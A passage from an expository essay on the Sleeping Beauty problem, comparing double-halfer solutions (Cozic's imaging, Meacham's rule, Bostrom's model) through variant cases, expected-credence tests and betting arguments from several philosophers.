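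That figure depends on the equal split. If Beauty gives a fraction t of the probability of tails to the Monday waking and the rest to the Tuesday one, her credence in heads after the news is 1/(1 + t). It stays at 1/2 only when t is 1, meaning she was already certain on waking that it was Monday.

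## Other routes to one half, and the tests they face

The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Nick Bostrom have better-known defences of the double-halfer answer, which do not need the claim that "it is Monday" is news of a change. Each reaches Cozic's figures for Beauty by a different rule. The three rules give different answers in cases slightly more complicated than hers.

### Meacham's rule and Bostrom's hybrid model

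Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, separates the question of which possible world Beauty is in from the question of where she is in it. His rule ignores her previous credences. It starts from her priors, the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all, and has three steps:

1. Set every centred world that her present evidence excludes to zero.
2. Share out her credence among the possible worlds that still have at least one centre, in the ratio of their priors.
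3. Divide each world's credence among its surviving centres, again in the ratio of their priors.

Waking rules out neither heads nor tails, so each keeps probability 1/2. Learning that it is Monday rules out TT (tails and Tuesday) but not TM (tails and Monday), so tails keeps its full 1/2. Neither step depends on which world is closest to which.

One of Meacham's reasons for the rule is a problem for Lewis. Suppose someone gives a small credence to the story that scientists create a batch of brains in vats every second, each with experiences exactly like hers, and destroy them half a second later. On Lewis's account, her credence in the story stays the same each time the brains would be created and falls each time they would be destroyed. As the seconds pass, she becomes almost certain that the story is false, although she has observed nothing that counts against it.

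The rule has its own awkward consequence, which Meacham describes. Suppose that if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday, and if it lands heads, a second coin decides the colour of Monday's room. When she sees black, she rules out half of the heads worlds but none of the tails worlds, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing white would have the same effect. Meacham argues that the counterintuitive results of his account are no worse than those of Lewis's. Cozic's Beauty avoids the drop to 1/3 because, before she looks, she gives 1/4 to each of four cases (heads and black, heads and white, TM, TT). Her credence in heads then stays at 1/2 whether she conditionalizes on the colour or images on it.

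Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, tries to keep conditionalization. On waking, his Beauty has credences of 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday, so her credence in heads given Monday is 2/3. But by the time she has been told that it is Monday, she is at a later point in her life. Bostrom therefore counts five possible stages: Monday before and after the news if the coin landed heads, the same two if it landed tails, and Tuesday. She then learns that she is now at one of the two informed stages. Before the news, she was certain that she was at neither, so calculating the conditional credence that would fix her new credence in heads would require dividing by zero. Conditionalization therefore does not determine her new credence, and she is free to hold 1/2.

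Bostrom argues for 1/2 with a bet. Beauty learns that this is her first Monday and is offered a gamble that pays $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row and loses her $100,000 if it does not. If the coin does not land heads ten times, the researchers will also go on waking her, with the usual amnesia, for a million days. By Lewis's reasoning, learning that this is the first waking raises her credence in ten heads from under one in a thousand to 99.8%, which makes the gamble worth about $798 to her. Bostrom thinks she would be crazy to take it. She would also refuse it under imaging, which moves the probability of every later waking to the first Monday in the same possible world, so her credence in ten heads stays at 1 in 1,024.

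### Three outcomes and three thousand weeks

The figures for the next case come from applying Cozic's and Meacham's rules to it, though neither of them discusses it. A random device has three equally likely outcomes. Under outcome A, Beauty wakes on Monday only; under B, on Monday and Tuesday; and under C, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On waking, a halfer gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 and divides it equally among that outcome's waking days. Then the experimenter tells Beauty that it is Tuesday.

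| Rule | Credence in B | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, conditionalizing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer, conditionalizing | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Meacham's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Imaging, with B the closest outcome to A | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under imaging, A's probability of 1/3 has to move to some Tuesday waking. If one extra waking is a smaller change than two, all of that probability goes to B. This looks wrong, because Beauty wakes on Tuesday in both B and C, so the news rules out A but fits the other two equally well. A researcher who found Beauty awake on Tuesday without having seen the device would give B and C 1/2 each.

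Cozic could answer that when Beauty learns it is Tuesday, she learns both a fixed fact, that the outcome was not A, and the day. If she conditionalizes on the fixed fact and then images on the day, her credences in B and C are 1/2 each. But then how close one outcome is to another has no effect, and her credences in the outcomes match those from Meacham's rule.

Bostrom describes a case that poses a problem this repair does not solve. Beauty lives for 3,000 weeks. In odd-numbered weeks she wakes on Monday only, in even-numbered weeks on Monday and Tuesday, and she forgets each waking. There is no coin, and she knows everything about her life except where in it she is. On waking, she assigns probability 1/3 to being in an odd week, since a third of her wakings fall in one. When she learns that it is Monday, this should rise to 1/2, because half of the Mondays are in odd weeks. Conditionalization,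 Bostrom's model and Meacham's rule (with equal priors for the wakings) all give 1/2.

Imaging gives a different result, though Bostrom never applies it. The closest Monday to an even-week Tuesday is presumably the day before, so each Tuesday's probability stays in its own even week and the credence in an odd week stays at 1/3. Beauty would think an even week twice as likely as an odd one while knowing that odd and even weeks have equally many Mondays. The case shares all three features that led Cozic to treat Beauty's news as updating. He can't easily pick a different closest Monday, because he needs the day before in the original Sleeping Beauty problem.

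The same thing happens if the researchers repeat the coin experiment and Beauty does not know which run she is in. Bostrom calculates that her waking credence in heads for the current run is 5/12 with two runs and approaches 1/3 with many. In his model, this credence changes to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Under imaging it would not change, so imaging conflicts with Elga's premise whenever there is more than one run.

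### What Beauty expects to believe

Someone who is about to learn more about a fixed fact should not expect her credence to rise or fall on average, because that expectation would already give her a reason to change it. Double-halfers fail this test. On their figures, Beauty wakes with credence 3/4 in Monday and 1/4 in Tuesday. Her credence in heads will be 1/2 if she hears that it is Monday and 0 if she hears that it is Tuesday. The average is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, but her present credence is 1/2. Elga's answer passes the test (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), and so does Lewis's (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2).

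The gap grows with the number of wakings. In another of Bostrom's versions, tails brings a million further wakings. On waking, Beauty's credence that it is Monday is then barely above 1/2, and the average drops to about 1/4. *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint: on hearing that this is her first waking, Beauty rules out 99.9999% of the tails situations she might have been in, and her credence in tails does not change. (Lewis's alternative is that she becomes all but certain that a fair coin lands heads.)

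One could reply, using Bostrom's distinction between stages, that Beauty's waking credence in heads given Monday need not match the credence she should have after hearing the news, because she will then be at a different stage. But the test uses only her credence about the day and her knowledge of how she will respond to the news, not any conditional credences. Besides, anyone who learns something moves from a stage before learning it to a stage after. Bostrom agrees that this usually makes no difference, and he treats Beauty as an exception because of the bets and thought experiments that favour 1/2 in the first place.

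Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* offers a more radical reply. It holds that rationality places no basic constraints on how credences at different times fit together. What Beauty should believe depends on her evidence at the time, and she should treat her own past and future opinions as she would treat other people's. Builes defends 1/2 by measuring a credence's inaccuracy as its squared distance from the truth. Minimizing the expected total inaccuracy over all her wakings gives Beauty a waking credence in heads of 1/3, while minimizing the expected average gives 1/2. He argues that someone who cares only about her present moment, and does not know which moment it is, should minimize the expected average. Once Beauty learns that it is Monday, both methods give 1/2.

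However, the test can be restated so that it involves only one moment. Suppose a researcher has all of Beauty's evidence, reasons as she does and also knows the day. He is better informed than she is, and she expects his credence in heads to average 3/8. If she should treat her later self as she treats other people, it is hard to see why she should defer to neither of them.

Cozic cannot use Builes's reply, since imaging is a rule for getting from earlier credences to later ones. The average goes wrong because imaging here can move probability from heads to tails but never from tails to heads. The news that it is Monday moves probability only within tails, while the news that it is Tuesday moves the 1/2 on HM to TT, because heads brings no Tuesday waking.

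### A second coin

In 2012 the philosopher Michael Titelbaum added a second fair coin to the problem. The researchers toss it on Tuesday whether or not Beauty is awake, and the result affects nothing. The question is how confident Beauty should be, on waking, that today's coin will land heads.

In HM, today's coin is Monday's and lands heads, which contributes 1/2. In TM, it lands tails and contributes nothing. In TT, today's coin is Tuesday's, which lands heads half the time, so this case adds half of 1/4, or 1/8. The total is 5/8. Beauty would therefore expect heads even if she were holding the coin and knew that it was fair and had not been tossed yet. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Titelbaum considers the 5/8 result an embarrassment for double-halfers in particular, because they disagreed with Lewis to avoid this kind of confidence about a future toss.

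Pust's 2023 reply, *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that 1/2 is any better supported than 5/8. Both figures come from direct inference, the step from a known chance to a matching credence. One inference starts from the coin toss, since a fair toss on a day when Beauty is awake has a 1/2 chance of heads. The other starts from the experiment as a whole. There is a 1/2 chance that it contains a single toss on a waking day, which lands heads; a 1/4 chance that it contains two such tosses, one heads and one tails; and a 1/4 chance that no toss on a waking day lands heads. The result is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. When two such inferences conflict, the usual rule is to prefer the one based on the more specific description. Pust argues that neither description is more specific here, because one describes a toss within an experiment and the other describes an experiment,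 so the inferences cancel each other and direct inference supports neither answer.

Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, answers that the second inference assumes the halfer position. The single waking-day toss lands heads exactly when Monday's coin does, so giving that case a probability of 1/2 already assumes the halfer answer. A thirder can reject this step on the ground that Beauty has further evidence. Being awake today tells her that the coin landed tails or it is Monday, and learning that at least one of two claims is true normally raises the probability of each. To show that she could have lacked this evidence, Ackermans imagines her asleep and dreaming lucidly, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. The double-halfer has to trust the known chance for Monday's coin but not for today's, and Ackermans argues that they have no argument for treating the two differently.

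A halfer will deny that being awake is evidence about the coin, so this does not refute halfing on premises that halfers accept. It does break the stalemate that Pust described. Builes grants that Titelbaum's case is a strong objection to double-halfers whose main motive is to match their credences to the chances, but says his own motive is different. The objection applies to Cozic, who accepts Elga's premise for exactly that reason. Imaging does not help him, because the 5/8 arises on waking, before there is any new information to image on.

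### Conitzer's two coins

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, raises an objection based on the kind of problem Meacham found in the black and white rooms. The "Halfer Rule" of his title is the part of Meacham's rule that concerns possible worlds, by which Beauty rules out the worlds her evidence excludes and keeps the ratios between her credences in the rest. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the result. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. She wakes and sees heads. Conitzer asks how confident she should be that the two coins landed the same way.

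When Beauty sees heads, the Halfer Rule gives her a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, though the answer seems obviously to be 1/2, since how one fair coin landed is no evidence about whether another matches it. Seeing heads rules out only the world where both coins landed tails. The rule gives 1/3 to each of the other three worlds, and the coins match in only one of them. Seeing tails would also have led to 1/3. Beauty therefore knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will be 1/3 on either day, yet her credence on Sunday is 1/2. Conitzer then has the experimenter tell her the day. Only two worlds remain, and her credence returns to 1/2, as she knew it would whichever day she heard. This time she expects her credence to change without sleeping or losing any memory in between.

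Cozic need not follow the Halfer Rule. How a coin landed on Sunday is a fixed fact, so by his own distinction seeing it calls for revising, and Beauty should conditionalize on her centred worlds. (This application of his view and the figures below are in neither paper.) Before she looks, there are eight centred worlds, one for each pair of results on each day, and she gives each a credence of 1/8. Seeing heads leaves four, each with a credence of 1/4: HH on Monday, HH on Tuesday, HT on Monday and TH on Tuesday (the first letter is the first coin's result). The coins match in two of these four, so her credence that they match is 1/2.

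Conitzer gets the same figure for a halfer who treats her present waking as a random draw from the wakings she actually has. He warns that this approach leads to a paradox in a case of John Pittard's, where two people with the same information have different credences.

Cozic's argument runs into trouble when Beauty hears that it is Monday and updates by imaging. The probability of HH on Tuesday moves to HH on Monday. If only the day changes, the probability of TH on Tuesday moves to TH on Monday, when the coin in front of her shows tails. She would then give 1/4 to that coin's having been tails, though she has just seen heads. To prevent this, Cozic has to restrict the choice to Mondays on which she sees heads, which leaves HH and HT. HH differs from TH in one coin, and HT differs in both. If the probability goes to HH, her credence that the coins match rises to 3/4. Her credence stays at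 1/2 only if the probability goes to HT, which requires counting a change in both coins as smaller than a change in one. If she had conditionalized on "it is Monday" instead, she would have reached 1/2 without comparing worlds.

### Fair bets

The best case for double-halfing comes from betting. In *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, Yamada considers two bets on heads. Beauty can take the early bet, which has a one-dollar stake, every time she wakes, and the late bet once, after she learns that it is Monday.

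Yamada argues that the fair odds do not depend on anyone's view about Beauty's credences. Over many weeks, the early bet wins once in each heads week and loses twice in each tails week, so it breaks even only if a win pays two dollars and a loss takes one. The late bet wins and loses equally often, so its fair odds are 1 to 1. At any other odds, a bookmaker could combine either bet with one on Sunday and guarantee that Beauty loses money.

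He then asks which credences explain these odds. She could weight the whole week's gains and losses by her waking credences. Or she could reason about the early bet as if today were Monday, since she can only lose on the later waking.

| Position | Early bet, by the whole week | Early bet, as if on Monday | Late bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Lewisian halfer | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
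| Double-halfer | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Only the double-halfer gets the fair odds in every column. A thirder can also reach 2 to 1 by counting only what her present bet causes and ignoring the stake she loses at the other waking. Yamada replies that a thirder who does this can no longer appeal to the long-run and bookmaker arguments, which add up several bets. This reply weakens the thirder's case but does not refute it, since her method still gives the right odds for both bets. Yamada does not consider his argument decisive, and says that double-halfers still have to defend their departure from conditionalization.

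His first method also improves on a reply of Bostrom's. A bookmaker who shares Beauty's ignorance offers her a bet at each waking that pays $10 if it is Monday and heads, costs $20 if it is Monday and tails, and is void on Tuesday. With credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in these three cases, the bet looks fair to her. After she learns that it is Monday, he offers her an even bet of $15 on tails, and she loses $5 overall however the coin landed. Bostrom says that she may refuse the first bet because tails would mean making it twice, but the second time it is void. If she counts by the week, she has equal credence in winning $10 on heads and losing $20 on tails. That is an expected loss of $5, which is a good reason to refuse.

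None of this favours imaging over the other routes, because any rule that gives 1/2 both times leads to the same odds. In the three-outcome case, the long-run standard counts against imaging. A Beauty who assigns B a probability of 2/3 after learning it is Tuesday would stake two dollars on B to win one. B and C turn up equally often on Tuesdays, so she would lose an average of 50 cents per bet.

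### The paper's reception

Philosophers who cite Cozic's paper usually do so in a list. Yamada lists him among the double-halfers, and Builes lists him among those who have questioned whether Beauty's credence in heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday. Neither discusses imaging. Pust and Ackermans leave him out of their lists of double-halfers. Zhang's objection about the unchanged coin is a rare direct response to the paper.

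Jean Baratgin, whom Cozic credits with first connecting Beauty to updating, and Bernard Walliser, co-author of the 2002 theorem at the centre of the imaging argument, later sided with the thirders. In *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* (2010), whose references include the theorem, they find that the answers of Elga and Lewis differ in a single parameter, which concerns Beauty's prior probability. They support Elga's value by taking her to be "fuzzy-minded" and Lewis's by taking her to be "blank-minded", and consider the first more natural. They then reinterpret the absent-minded driver, an older puzzle about a motorist who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, and conclude that it too favours Elga.
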